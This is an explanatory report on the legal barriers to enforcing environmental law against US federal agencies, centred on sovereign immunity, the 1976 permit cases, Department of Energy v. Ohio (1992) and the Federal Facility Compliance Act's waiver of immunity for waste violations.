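# Legal barriers to enforcing environmental law against US federal agencies

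## How environmental law applies to federal agencies

The United States government writes the country's environmental rules and also runs many of the sites to which they apply. Its agencies operate military bases, nuclear weapons plants, power stations, prisons, hospitals and laboratories. A site that a federal agency owns or operates is usually called a "federal facility". *The Procedures to Ensure Compliance by Federal Facilities with Environmental Quality Standards*, a study from the mid-1970s, put the number at more than 20,000 owned and 60,000 leased. Since 1970 Congress has required these facilities to meet pollution standards to the same extent as private ones. A company that breaks a pollution rule can expect orders, lawsuits and fines, but several legal doctrines, some of them much older than environmental law, prevent some of these measures from being used against a federal agency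 that breaks the same rule.

### The statutes and who runs them

The Clean Air Act, one of the five statutes that matter most for federal agencies, limits emissions from factories, power plants and vehicles. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national air standards for six common pollutants, including lead, ozone and sulfur dioxide, and each state writes a plan for meeting them. EPA's *Clean Air Act (CAA) and Federal Facilities* says that a federal site must usually get a permit from the state or local regulator, pay the fee, stay within the limits and keep records.

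The Clean Water Act forbids discharges from a pipe, ditch or similar outlet into the nation's waters without a permit. The permit turns national limits into specific obligations and a timetable for one discharger. EPA's *Clean Water Act (CWA) and Federal Facilities* explains that the discharger must measure its own effluent and report the results, generally monthly or quarterly.

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) deals with waste and has three programs, for hazardous waste, ordinary solid waste and underground storage tanks, according to EPA's *Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) and Federal Facilities*. The Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974 sets standards for public water systems and applies to agencies that supply water. In Hawaii, for example, three Army systems serve more than 50,000 people, and EPA reached a settlement with the Army over violations there in fiscal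 2025. The Superfund law (formally the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act) deals with existing contamination and divides the cost of cleanup regardless of fault. EPA's *Enforcement at Federal Facilities* notes that EPA can put badly contaminated federal sites on the same national priority list as private ones.

States administer and enforce most federal environmental law. A state that wants to issue water permits sends EPA a description of its program and a statement from its attorney general that state law gives it enough authority. Once EPA approves the program, it stops issuing its own permits for those waters, though it can still object to individual permits and can withdraw its approval if the state runs the program badly. Other statutes have similar arrangements. For drinking water, 49 states hold the main enforcement role, according to the Congressional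 Research Service's *Safe Drinking Water Act (SDWA)*. Superfund is the exception, and EPA mostly runs it itself, according to the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property. EPA can also enforce the law where a state has taken over, but regulators other than EPA do most of the administering and enforcing, according to EPA's *Other Regulators*, so a federal agency that refuses to answer to a state is refusing to answer to the main regulator.

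### The enforcers and their tools

EPA usually acts against a violator first through its own administrative procedure, not in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Federal Pollution Control Laws* (2026) counts more than ten new administrative cases for every new lawsuit. EPA can order the violator to fix the problem. Under some statutes it can withdraw a permit, and under most it can impose an administrative penalty, which is a fine that needs no court judgment. The maximum is mostly between $20,000 and $70,000 per violation, and each day a violation continues often counts as a separate violation.

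If the violator ignores all this, EPA has to go to court. No statute lets EPA conduct its own enforcement suits, so it refers the case to the Justice Department, which decides whether to file. A judge can impose fines, often larger ones, and can issue an injunction, which is an order to do or stop doing something. Disobeying an injunction is contempt of court, punishable by further fines or jail. The Justice Department can also prosecute polluters who acted with the required degree of intent or negligence.

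States use their own laws to enforce the programs that EPA has approved. Private parties and states can also sue violators under federal environmental statutes that authorize these "citizen suits." The plaintiff must usually give notice first, often 60 days, and cannot sue if the government is already diligently pursuing the same violation. A successful plaintiff can get an injunction and legal costs. Some statutes also allow fines, which go to the US Treasury.

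Much of the case law depends on the difference between punitive and coercive fines. A punitive fine penalizes a violation that has already happened, while a coercive fine accumulates until the violator obeys a court order. Suppose a plant dumps solvent for three months and then stops. A punitive fine would cover those three months. A coercive fine would apply only if a judge ordered the plant to take some step, such as installing a treatment tank by September, and the plant missed the deadline. It would then owe a set amount each day until the tank was installed. An operator that faces only coercive fines can therefore pollute until a court issues an order, and it owes nothing if it then obeys.

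### A duty to obey and a means of enforcing it

Almost every major environmental statute plainly requires federal agencies to comply, but that duty does not settle whether anyone can enforce it. The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Environmental Laws at Federal Facilities* observed in 1990 that the dispute has been over which remedies exist and who is entitled to them.

The Clean Water Act requires a federal agency to have a discharge permit, but it lets EPA issue orders and fines only against a "person", and its definition of that term leaves out the United States. A federal site that discharges without a permit is as out of compliance as a factory would be, but its discharge is not "unlawful" in the Act's own terms. The Supreme Court explained this in a footnote to *EPA v. State Water Resources Control Board* (1976), which lawyers usually call EPA v. California.

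### Two immunities

Sovereign immunity is the rule that no person, company or state can sue or fine the United States unless Congress has consented. This consent, called a waiver, must be written in a statute and covers only what the statute clearly states.

Intergovernmental immunity restricts only states. It comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts federal law above state law. Without Congress's permission, states may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it or its contractors. The Supreme Court set out the principle in *McCulloch v. Maryland* in 1819. A century later, in *Johnson v. Maryland*, it held that a state could not require a mail truck driver to pass a state examination before doing the job.

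If a state inspector orders an Army depot to shut down a boiler until it has a state permit, intergovernmental immunity blocks the order because it is direct state regulation of a federal activity. Sovereign immunity is not at issue, since nobody has sued or asked for money. It does become an issue if a local resident asks a federal court to fine the Army under a federal statute. The resident then needs the government's consent to the claim, called a waiver, but does not face intergovernmental immunity because no state is regulating the Army.

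In practice, each statute's federal-facilities section both consents to suits against agencies and lets states regulate them. It sets out how far agencies must obey the statute and how far others can enforce it against them. Under the clear-statement rule, judges will not read the section to give up an immunity unless it does so plainly. Because the same section covers both suits and state regulation, lawyers often use "waiving sovereign immunity" to mean consenting to either one.

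### The permit cases of 1976

Laws of 1956 on water and 1959 on air told federal agencies only to cooperate with state officials, "insofar as practicable" and as far as their budgets allowed. These laws had little effect. A 1970 Senate report called federal agencies "notoriously laggard" about pollution, and that year Congress made compliance mandatory in the Clean Air Act. Every agency "shall comply with" federal, state and local "requirements respecting control and abatement of air pollution", to the same extent as any person. The 1972 water law used almost the same words. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises agencies on procedure, estimated in 1975 that the government had spent about $2.4 billion on pollution equipment at its sites over eight years, but found that violations persisted.

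Kentucky's air plan, which EPA had approved, barred any source of air pollution from operating without a permit. In 1972 state officials wrote to Army posts including Fort Knox, to two power plants of the Tennessee Valley Authority (a federal utility), and to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose plant at Paducah enriched uranium, asking them to apply for permits. All of them declined, but they were willing to provide their data, and the Tennessee Valley Authority even supplied its figures on Kentucky's application forms. The dispute was over who had authority, and the lower courts found it unnecessary to decide whether any of the sites exceeded Kentucky's limits.

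Kentucky argued that only permits let it compel polluters to provide data and set and enforce cleanup schedules, and that a duty it could not administer was meaningless. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two in *Hancock v. Train* (1976). The Court agreed that federal sites had to meet Kentucky's emission limits and schedules, but held that "requirements" meant those limits and schedules, not permits, because states could regulate federal installations only where Congress had given "clear and unambiguous" authorization.

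The Court relied partly on the Act's wording, since Congress had not written "all requirements". The House bill had used "emission standards" and the Senate bill "requirements", and the committee that merged them gave no sign that it had settled a disagreement about state control. The Court also pointed to the citizen-suit section, which it considered the only enforcement tool the Act gave states against federal facilities. That section let a state sue a federal site in federal court, but only over emission standards and schedules.

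The Court also reasoned that a permit requirement amounted to a power to close a federal installation, because a plant without a permit could not run at all, even if it met every other state rule. This is the stronger half of the opinion. There is some sense in wanting Congress to be explicit before a state official can shut a uranium plant for lacking a permit, although the Act already let the President exempt a site in the "paramount interest" of the country, which would have covered the extreme case. The textual half is weaker, and the clear-statement rule decided the case. The Court conceded that Kentucky's division of labor was reasonable and that it might have agreed with the state if the law had not required a clear authorization.

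The Court decided the water case the same day, also by seven to two. EPA had approved California's permit program in 1973 for every discharger except federal agencies, and had told Washington State that it had no power to hand over permits for federal sites. The two states had a stronger case than Kentucky because the water law, unlike the air law of the time, created a national permit system and required federal agencies to pay "reasonable service charges", which closely resembled permit fees. The Court ruled against them, saying the phrase could just as well mean sewage charges. It also noted that federal dischargers still needed a permit from EPA, which had to include any stricter state limits. The defeat was therefore milder than Kentucky's, since the Clean Air Act had no operating-permit program of its own until 1990.

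In 1970 President Nixon ordered federal agencies to conform to state air and water standards and plans. While the permit cases were in the lower courts, he replaced that order with one that separated state "substantive standards", which agencies should meet, from state administrative procedures, which they could disregard. The legal scholar Robert Percival argues in his 1993 article *Overcoming Interpretive Formalism* that the new order was meant to strengthen the agencies' position in court, and that the Supreme Court then relied on the distinction. He also argues more broadly that a presumption suited to private law has let agencies escape duties that Congress plainly meant them to carry.

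### Congress's reply

Both opinions closed by inviting Congress to amend the law if it disagreed, and Congress responded four months later by passing RCRA. A House committee had wanted to leave enforcement against federal sites to EPA alone, but the final text did not do this. Under *42 USC 6961*, the federal-facilities section of RCRA, agencies must obey requirements "both substantive and procedural", explicitly including those for permits.

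In 1977 Congress also rewrote the sections for air (*42 USC 7418*) and water (*33 USC 1323*). The old text required agencies to comply with "requirements", while the new text covers "all" requirements, procedural as well as substantive, and adds "administrative authority, and process and sanctions". Agencies must now comply to the same extent as "any nongovernmental entity" rather than "any person", which rules out the argument that an agency need only do what other governments do.

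EPA explained the new section to its regional offices in a memorandum, *State Regulation of Federal Facilities Under the Federal Water Pollution Control Act*. States could no longer leave federal sites out of their permit programs, just as they could not leave out steel mills. Every state then running a water program had signed an agreement with EPA that excluded federal facilities, so all of those agreements had to change. EPA also concluded that state inspectors could enter federal property, because the new section let the President exempt property "and access to such property", which would make no sense unless states otherwise had access.

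The new wording settled the permit question but left the meaning of "sanctions" open. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court held that neither the Clean Water Act nor RCRA let states impose punitive fines on federal agencies. Congress responded with the Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992, which allowed such fines for waste violations only. EPA cannot sue another executive agency because, according to EPA's *Overview of the Enforcement Process for Federal Facilities*, the Justice Department reads the Constitution as forbidding it. EPA can only use orders and penalties within the executive branch, and only some statutes allow these. States and citizens can sue, within limits. The President can exempt a site, military secrecy can keep evidence out of reach, and the contractors who run some government sites have a different legal status from the agencies that hire them.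 All of these barriers would apply to enforcement against a federal program to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

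## The 1992 Supreme Court decision that barred fines for past violations

### The Fernald suit

The Department of Energy owned a uranium-processing plant at Fernald, Ohio, and hired a contractor to run it. In 1986 Ohio sued the Department in federal court for violating the Clean Water Act, RCRA, and the state laws Ohio had passed to run both programs itself. The Department disputed few of the facts. It admitted that the plant had contaminated soil, air and surface water with radioactive material, had exceeded some of the limits in its water permit, and had not built parts of its pollution controls as the permit required. The plant also lacked the permit required by RCRA when Ohio sued.

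Before the trial judge ruled on the Department's motion to dismiss the case, the two sides proposed to settle almost everything through a consent decree, which a judge approves and can enforce as a court order. They put one claim on hold until a technical study was complete, and Ohio dropped all its other requests except the one for fines over past violations. They also agreed that the Department would pay $250,000 if it lost, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), which reprints the Supreme Court's opinions. If the courts allowed fines under both state and federal law, the Department would pay only the state fines, which were lower but would go to Ohio rather than the US Treasury.

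The Department also conceded that it needed permits like any other polluter, and that a court could issue an injunction against it and impose coercive fines if it disobeyed. It denied only that Congress had consented to punitive fines.

Each of the two statutes has a citizen-suit section and a federal-facilities section, so Ohio could look for that consent in four places. The citizen-suit sections could support only fines under federal law, while the federal-facilities sections might also cover fines under state law. The judges who heard the case disagreed about nearly all of the four sections.

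| Did Congress consent to punitive fines in this section? | Trial court (1988) | Sixth Circuit appeals court (1990) | Supreme Court majority (1992) | Supreme Court dissent (1992) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Water Act, citizen suits | Yes | Not decided | No | Yes |
| Clean Water Act, federal facilities | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| RCRA, citizen suits | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| RCRA, federal facilities | Yes | No | No | No |

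Other appeals courts had also split. The Ninth Circuit had found no consent in the water law's federal-facilities section, while the Tenth Circuit had found consent in the law's citizen-suit section.

Justice David Souter, writing for the majority, started from the clear-statement rule, under which any waiver must be "unequivocal" and judges must read it in the government's favor, going no further than its words require. The rule put the burden on Ohio. James Feldman, who argued for the Department, told the Justices that he did not have to prove his own reading of the statutes, but that Ohio had to prove Congress had clearly and unambiguously agreed to pay, according to the transcript (U.S. Supreme Court, *United States Department of Energy v. Ohio*, 1991).

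### Whether the United States is a "person"

Ohio's most natural argument was based on the citizen-suit sections of the Clean Water Act and RCRA. The Clean Water Act's section lets a citizen, which includes a state, sue "any person (including … the United States …)" and lets the court apply "any appropriate civil penalties" under the Act's penalty section. RCRA's section is nearly the same. Someone who read only these sections would probably conclude that a court could fine the United States.

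The majority reasoned that a section that incorporates another also incorporates its limits, and the penalty sections apply only to a "person". The Clean Water Act's general definition of that word covers individuals, companies, states, cities and interstate bodies, and RCRA's also covers government corporations. Neither definition includes the United States, and Souter thought Congress had omitted it deliberately, given how many other public bodies it had named.

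Ohio replied that the citizen-suit sections override the general definition by naming the United States as a person. Souter granted that this was plausible, but noted that elsewhere in the statutes, when Congress wanted a special definition to govern a whole section, it wrote "for the purpose of this section" or something similar. The citizen-suit sections name the United States only in a parenthesis after the first use of "person". He concluded that the parenthesis only makes the United States a possible defendant. This reading still gives every word an effect, since a citizen can win punitive fines from a private polluter and an injunction, backed by coercive fines, against a federal one.

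Justice Byron White, joined by Justices Harry Blackmun and John Paul Stevens, dissented on this point. He noted that the water law's general definitions apply "except as otherwise specifically provided", and he thought the citizen-suit section was clearly such an exception because it names the United States as a defendant and then authorizes fines.

Both readings are defensible. Souter's comparison with the other definitions is evidence of how Congress drafted these statutes, and White does not fully answer it. But a drafter who wanted to spare federal agencies from fines could have done so with a few words in this section, and would have had little reason to rely on a definition in another. At oral argument, one Justice told Ohio's lawyer, Jack Van Kley, that the waiver was much clearer in the citizen-suit section than in the section he had spent most of his time on. Van Kley preferred the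 latter because a fine under the citizen-suit section would have moved money from the Department to the Treasury, and he thought a fine payable to the state would deter agencies more.

### "Sanctions" and an unexplained phrase in the water law

Van Kley preferred the Clean Water Act's federal-facilities section, whose 1977 text subjects agencies to "process and sanctions" as well as to requirements. Ohio argued that a fine is the most ordinary kind of sanction.

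Souter agreed that "sanction" can cover punitive fines, but it can equally mean a penalty that a court uses to force obedience, and he cited a page of cases using it that way. In the passage, "sanction" appears twice, each time joined to "process", which usually refers to court procedure and the enforcement of court orders. The duties themselves appear separately, as "requirements". Courts commonly enforce their orders by holding people in contempt until they comply, so Souter inferred that Congress meant coercive sanctions of that kind. Some of his colleagues had been less impressed when Feldman made this argument in court, and one had been sarcastic about the idea that Congress drafts so subtly.

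The same section also limits the government's liability to civil penalties "arising under Federal law" and those that state or local courts impose to enforce their own orders. The second category plainly refers to coercive fines. The first is much harder to explain, because if Congress had meant only coercive fines there too, it could have written "imposed by any court to enforce its orders" and covered federal, state and local courts together. The separate phrase suggests that Congress had some other kind of federal penalty in mind, as Souter admitted.

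Feldman argued that the phrase covers fines for disobeying a federal court, since those arise under federal law. A Justice told him, "That isn't what it says." Souter did not adopt Feldman's explanation either. He objected to Ohio's reading because there was no fine it could apply to. The only section of the Act that creates punitive fines applies only to "persons", and he had already held that the United States is not one.

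Ohio argued that penalties under its own law arose under federal law because EPA had approved the state's program to stand in for the federal one. Souter rejected this argument by comparing the phrase with almost identical wording in the statute that gives federal courts their general jurisdiction. Courts had long held that a claim based on state law does not "arise under" federal law in that statute, even when the state could not have acted without federal approval. He thought Congress had probably meant the same thing here. In a footnote he added that if the two meanings were equally likely, the government would still win under the rule of narrow reading.

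White replied persuasively that state water programs are tied far more closely to federal law than most state laws that need federal approval. A state that wants to run one must adopt fines, and EPA's regulations set their minimum size. EPA reviews the state's water standards, can object to individual permits, and can enforce a state permit itself. Obeying a state permit counts as obeying the Act. In another case that term, EPA had told the Court that whether a discharger meets a state standard is a question of federal law. White concluded that "arising under Federal law" protects agencies only from state laws that EPA has never reviewed.

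Unlike the majority's interpretation, that one gives the phrase some effect. Souter wrote that the question of what Congress meant had "no satisfactory answer". Congress might have been preparing for a later amendment, a drafter might have thought the fines were already available, or "perhaps someone was careless". White objected that demanding a clear waiver does not justify assuming that Congress wrote nonsense. But his own reading has a weakness that came up at argument. If state fines arise under federal law because EPA approved the program, then perhaps every state suit to collect one belongs in federal court, a result that even Van Kley was reluctant to accept. Van Kley had to argue that the same words mean different things in the two statutes, which is possible but hard to call unmistakable.

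This part of the decision depends on the clear-statement rule more than any other part does. Courts normally try to give every phrase some effect, so White would have the stronger argument about the phrase if the rule didn't apply. Under the rule, Souter needed only to show that the clear part of the section covers coercive fines and that the wider part is uncertain.

### "All requirements" in the waste law

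RCRA's federal-facilities section does not mention civil penalties, and the Court ruled unanimously against Ohio on it. The section makes agencies obey "all" requirements, "both substantive and procedural". Ohio argued that Congress had chosen these words in response to *Hancock v. Train*, where the absence of "all" had counted against Kentucky, and that they should therefore be read as removing every immunity.

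Souter looked at the examples Congress had given in the section, which lists permits, reports, injunctions, and the sanctions a court may use to enforce an injunction. Permits and reports help a regulator check whether a site is complying, while injunctions and the sanctions that enforce them compel future compliance. None of them penalizes past violations. The section's last sentence also removes immunity only from court sanctions that enforce an injunction. Souter reasoned that Congress would hardly have mentioned these coercive sanctions twice and left out punitive fines if it had wanted to allow them.

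He also distinguished an agency's duties from the means of enforcing them. Even if "all requirements" means that an agency must obey every procedural rule, it doesn't mean that anyone can fine the agency for having broken one. White agreed that this section does not clearly waive immunity from punitive fines. He would have allowed fines under RCRA only through its citizen-suit section.

### Whether coercive fines do the same work

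Ohio's practical argument was that agencies would not obey the Clean Water Act unless they faced fines for past violations. White cited figures to support it. In 1988 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that federal facilities failed to comply with the act twice as often as private industry. A 1991 House report put the RCRA compliance rate of the Defense and Energy Departments 10 to 15 percent below that of private industry. In figures given to Congress in 1989, the Energy Department estimated that taxpayers might pay $40 billion to $70 billion over the next twenty years to clean up or contain the contamination at its sites.

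Federal agencies had a worse record than companies by these numbers, but that does not prove the absence of fines was the cause. Old equipment, secrecy and tight budgets could have produced some of the gap.

Souter accepted that, without the threat of punitive fines, an agency might break laws it would otherwise have obeyed, but he thought Ohio was too pessimistic. An agency that ignored an injunction would face coercive fines, and its officials might face jail. Once coercive fines begin, he wrote, they can be "every dollar as onerous" as punitive ones, so an agency that planned to ignore the law indefinitely could end up paying heavily.

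A coercive fine applies only if an agency disobeys a court order, so an agency that complies on the day of the order pays nothing for its earlier violations. Suppose that running a treatment system costs a federal site $1,000 a day, and the site leaves it off for two years, saving $730,000. A state then sues and wins an injunction, with a coercive fine of $5,000 for each day of disobedience. If the site turns the system on that same day, it owes no fine and keeps the full $730,000.

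A punitive fine at the same daily rate would total $3.65 million, leaving the site $2.92 million worse off than if it had complied from the start. Such a fine would deter violations even if enforcement were unreliable. The expected fine is $3.65 million multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so breaking the law stops being worthwhile once that chance exceeds one in five. With coercive fines alone, the expected fine for those two years is zero, however likely a lawsuit is. The site would owe $3.65 million only if it defied the court for another two years.

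The arithmetic works only if a federal agency responds to money much as a company does, which is doubtful. Officials do not personally keep what their agency saves, and Congress can replace money that a fine takes away. Some judgments come out of a general government fund instead of the agency's own budget. Souter worried that punitive fines could drain public money even when the official in charge was willing and able to comply from then on.

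Van Kley answered at oral argument that a fine hurts an agency in other ways. The agency may lose money it worked hard to get from Congress, and it has to explain the loss when it asks for more. He said the stigma matters most, and that some agencies had offered to pay Ohio as long as nobody called the payment a civil penalty. Justice Antonin Scalia doubted that most administrators were "terribly embarrassable people", and said a court order telling an agency to stop breaking the law would already embarrass it.

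Van Kley was arguing his client's case, but his story about the payments is some evidence that the label matters. The agreed $250,000 was too small to matter much to a department facing a cleanup bill in the tens of billions. Even so, a state that can demand a fine for past violations has something to bargain with before trial, and an agency that has already stopped polluting cannot wait for the case to become moot. The majority's reply shows that courts can eventually make a federal polluter obey, but it gives an agency little reason to obey before a lawsuit succeeds.

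### The clear-statement rule since 1992

The rule that decided the case has two parts. A court must first find a clear waiver, then read it narrowly when deciding which claims and remedies it covers. The law professor Gregory Sisk treats these as separate rules in *Twilight for the Strict Construction of Waivers of Federal Sovereign Immunity* (2014), as he explained in an abstract reprinted in Turtle Talk's *Gregory Sisk on Strict Construction of Federal Waivers of Sovereign Immunity* (2013). The second rule, which his title refers to, matters more for Fernald because the dispute was over what Ohio could collect from the Department, not whether Congress had let it sue.

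The Court stated the second rule firmly in *Lane v. Peña* (1996). The US Merchant Marine Academy had dismissed a student, James Lane, after a doctor diagnosed him with diabetes. A federal statute forbade disability discrimination in programs run by federal agencies, and a judge ordered the Academy to take him back. Lane also sought damages. Writing for seven Justices, O'Connor (1996) held that he could not recover them because a waiver covers damages only if it does so unambiguously, and records of congressional debates cannot make up for unclear text. She admitted that the statute's remedies were "somewhat bewildering", since an agency would owe damages when it funded a discriminatory program but not when it ran one. She wrote that Congress was free to hold the government accountable for a violation without requiring it to pay damages.

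That is very close to the result at Fernald. In each case a court could order the agency to comply with the law but could not make it pay for past violations. Stevens, who had joined White's dissent four years earlier, dissented again. He complained that the majority had used "an amalgam of judge-made rules" to defeat what Congress clearly wanted, according to the text on FindLaw.

*Federal Aviation Administration et al. v. Cooper* (2012) concerned the scope of a waiver of sovereign immunity whose existence was not in doubt. Federal agencies had improperly shared the records of Stanmore Cooper, a pilot who had concealed that he had HIV. The Privacy Act lets people recover "actual damages" for deliberate violations, and Cooper sought compensation for emotional distress. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him five to three. It held that a statute is ambiguous whenever it can plausibly be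 read so that the government does not have to pay, and that courts must resolve the ambiguity in the government's favor. Because "actual damages" can include distress or mean only financial loss, Cooper could not recover for his distress.

*Cooper* also softened the rule slightly. The Court wrote that Congress does not need to use "magic words", and that judges should apply their ordinary methods of interpretation before deciding that a waiver is unclear. A plaintiff can still win if the statute's text is strong enough, but this would not have helped Ohio much, since the 1992 majority also used ordinary methods and found the water law uncertain.

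### What *Kirtz* changed

The government tried to push the rule further in *Department of Agriculture Rural Development Rural Housing Service v. Kirtz* (2024) but lost in the U.S. Supreme Court. Reginald Kirtz had repaid a loan from the Department of Agriculture, but the Department kept telling a credit-reporting company that he was behind on his payments. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets consumers sue "any person" who breaks its rules, and it defines "person" to include any government agency. The Department argued that this was still not clear enough to allow suits against the government. Mann noted in *Federal agencies claim immunity from suit under the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, a preview of the case, that the Court had often read fairly clear text narrowly to protect the government.

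This time all nine Justices sided with the plaintiff. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion kept the clear-statement rule but held that Congress can satisfy it either by stating that it is removing immunity or by creating a right to sue and explicitly making that right available against the government. Congress can spread the necessary words over several sections. Its definition of a term is "virtually conclusive", and a court may depart from it only if applying it would be incompatible with the statute's scheme or defeat one of its main purposes.

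One passage in Gorsuch's opinion appears to undermine the Fernald ruling. In an earlier case, the government had proposed that agencies must follow the credit law but are not liable for violating it. Gorsuch called that distinction "wholly artificial" and found no basis for it in the law's text. Federal agencies are in roughly that position under the Clean Water Act, since they must obey the permit rules but cannot be fined for past violations.

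The statutes in the two cases define "person" differently, which weakens the resemblance. Gorsuch rejected the distinction because the credit law's definition covers agencies throughout the statute. The definitions in the Clean Water Act and RCRA, as they stood in 1992, left out the United States. A rule that makes definitions nearly conclusive therefore supports Souter's first step more than it undermines it, and *Kirtz* would be an odd authority for arguing that a court should ignore the definition of "person" in the penalty section.

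Other parts of the opinion could help Ohio more. The citizen-suit sections create a right to sue and name the United States as a defendant, which looks like the second kind of waiver. *Kirtz* also makes it harder to reject a waiver just because it depends on reading two sections together. But these points establish only that Ohio could sue, which the Department had already conceded. *Lane* and *Cooper* still govern which remedies are available, and *Kirtz* cites both with approval. The plaintiff, Kirtz, was also seeking compensation for harm to himself. Feldman had argued in 1991 that courts should require even clearer wording before allowing the government to be punished, citing an older case about railroads the government ran during the First World War. Congress had accepted "all laws and liabilities" in that case, but the Court still allowed only compensation, not penalties.

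A modern court might hesitate over the Clean Water Act's phrase "civil penalties arising under Federal law." Gorsuch asked whether a waiver was clear from all the relevant text taken together, and a judge who followed that approach might be less willing than Souter to leave the phrase without a meaning. But the judge would still have to find a punitive fine that applies to the United States, and under *Cooper* the government would win if any plausible reading avoided one.

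*Kirtz* did not mention the 1992 decision, and the Court soon read another waiver narrowly. In *United States v. Miller* (2025), the owners of a bankrupt Utah transport company had used its money to pay their own federal taxes. The official managing the bankruptcy tried to recover the payments under a federal provision that relies on state law. Congress had waived immunity for claims under that provision, but SCOTUSblog's *United States v. Miller* records that the Court refused, by eight votes to one, to extend the waiver to the underlying state-law claim. The statutes are different, but Ohio had met a similar obstacle when it argued that its state fines should count as federal because they belonged to a federal program. No later Supreme Court decision has undermined the 1992 decision's reasoning, and *Miller* suggests that the Justices remain cautious about reading a federal waiver to cover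 state law.

Allen (2022), in *Environmental Law*, argued that the rule of strict construction makes little sense for environmental waivers, given climate change and the scale of environmental damage. This is a reason for Congress to write broader waivers, but less clearly a reason for judges to read doubtful text broadly. Feldman defended the rule because it makes Congress confront and decide whether it wants states to fine federal agencies. Until Congress does so, agencies keep their immunity, even if most legislators believe they have already removed it.

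Congress was deciding the question for hazardous waste while the case was before the Court. Feldman told the Justices in December 1991 that the House and Senate had each passed amendments to RCRA that would clearly allow punitive fines, but had not yet reconciled their versions. The Court ruled against Ohio in April 1992, and the amendments became law that October.

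## What Congress waived in 1992, and which statutes still bar fines

President George H. W. Bush signed the Federal Facility Compliance Act on October 6, 1992. The committee that merged the House and Senate versions had added wording to counter the Supreme Court's ruling against Ohio, and Congress' *Joint Explanatory Statement of the Committee of Conference* says the new law "overrules" that decision. The law did so for waste, but the ruling still applies in full to water pollution, and whether it applies to air pollution depends on which federal appeals court covers the state.

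### The waiver for waste violations

The 1992 Act amended the Solid Waste Disposal Act, usually called RCRA. RCRA's federal-facilities section already made agencies obey "all" requirements, but Justice Souter had read "requirements" to mean an agency's duties, not the fines for neglecting them. In response, Congress defined the word to include administrative orders and all civil and administrative penalties, "regardless of whether such penalties or fines are punitive or coercive in nature" or whether the violation is isolated, intermittent or continuing. The statute's next sentence "expressly waives any immunity otherwise applicable to the United States" for all of these requirements.

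Congress added these sentences without removing the old ones. The U.S. Code section *Application of Federal, State, and local law to Federal facilities* still contains the passages about injunctions and court sanctions from which Souter inferred that Congress meant only coercive fines. That inference no longer matters, because the section now explicitly mentions punitive fines.

The reference to isolated violations concerns *Gwaltney of Smithfield v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), in which the Supreme Court held that citizens could not sue under the Clean Water Act over violations wholly in the past. The committee wrote that, despite that ruling, a federal agency could now be fined for any waste violation, single or repeated. But Congress did not also rewrite RCRA's citizen-suit section, so a private plaintiff must still meet that section's conditions. The committee also wrote that the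 waiver was not retroactive, so it did not help Ohio's claim over Fernald.

A separate clause added "each department, agency, and instrumentality of the United States" to the definition of "person". Souter had relied on the old definition to answer Ohio's citizen-suit argument, because RCRA's penalty section applies only to a "person". That section now covers federal agencies, so a court hearing a citizen suit should be able to apply it to them.

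The Act also defined the "reasonable service charges" that agencies must pay, a phrase the states had relied on in the 1976 water case. For waste, the phrase now covers the cost of issuing permits, reviewing plans and inspecting sites, along with any other charge that does not discriminate against the government.

### EPA's duties and the protection of employees

The 1992 Act lets EPA bring an administrative case against a federal agency in any of the three branches, and EPA must do so "in the same manner and under the same circumstances" as against anyone else. According to Congress, this means EPA must file a formal complaint over a violation at a federal site if it would file one over the same type of violation at a company or a city. Any settlement must be a consent order, an order whose terms both sides have accepted.

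Unlike a company, a federal agency must have the chance to confer with EPA's Administrator before an order against it becomes final. Congress did not specify when the meeting should take place or whether the Administrator had to attend in person. EPA was still collecting comments on both points some weeks later, according to staff notes attached to the White House's *Statement by the President* (1992). The agency facing the order can argue its case at the meeting, but nothing in the statute lets it veto the order.

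Federal employees do not owe civil penalties for acts within their official duties, but they can still go to prison under federal or state waste laws. Agencies can owe civil fines but cannot be convicted of a crime. If a base commander orders soldiers to bury drums of solvent illegally, a prosecutor can charge the commander, and the state can fine the Army.

States must spend the fines they collect from federal agencies on environmental projects, or on the costs of environmental protection and enforcement. The House wanted an exception only where a state's constitution required another use. The final text also makes an exception for state laws already in force when the Act passed, so a legislature cannot avoid the restriction by passing a new law. The restriction makes it harder for a state to treat a nearby base as a source of general revenue.

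The act also requires EPA to inspect federal hazardous waste sites every year, at the expense of the agency that owns or operates them. States with approved programs can inspect them too. The Senate had wanted the annual inspections to cover compliance with the air, water, drinking water, toxic substances and Superfund laws too, and the records to be public. The committee kept only the waste inspections.

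Agencies also won some concessions. EPA's *Federal Facilities Compliance Act Table* notes that waste on a government ship is generally not subject to RCRA until the crew transfers it to shore, but the exemption can lapse after 90 days if the ship is in reserve or the waste has moved to another vessel. EPA had to consult the Secretary of Defense before proposing rules on when military munitions become hazardous waste.

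### The arrangement for radioactive waste

The hardest problem in the negotiations was "mixed waste", which is both chemically hazardous and radioactive. Nuclear weapons plants had accumulated a great deal of it. RCRA bars the burial of many hazardous wastes until they are treated. To stop operators from keeping untreated waste indefinitely, it allows storage only in preparation for treatment, which EPA's regulations limited to one year. For some mixed waste no treatment technology existed, and for other kinds there was too little capacity. The Energy Department therefore could not treat this waste or lawfully bury it, and it broke the law by keeping it. An immediate waiver would have let states fine the Department for a violation it could not quickly end.

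Congress therefore delayed the new fines for illegal storage of mixed waste by three years, until October 1995. The Energy Department had told the committee that it needed three years to develop treatment plans and that this would be enough. The delay protected an agency only if it followed every other rule for managing the waste and no existing permit, agreement or order covered that waste. The Department had already signed agreements or received orders at Hanford in Washington State, Rocky Flats in Colorado and Savannah River in South Carolina, so the waiver of immunity applied to those from the first day. Courts could still issue injunctions during the three years, because agencies had no immunity from injunctions even before 1992.

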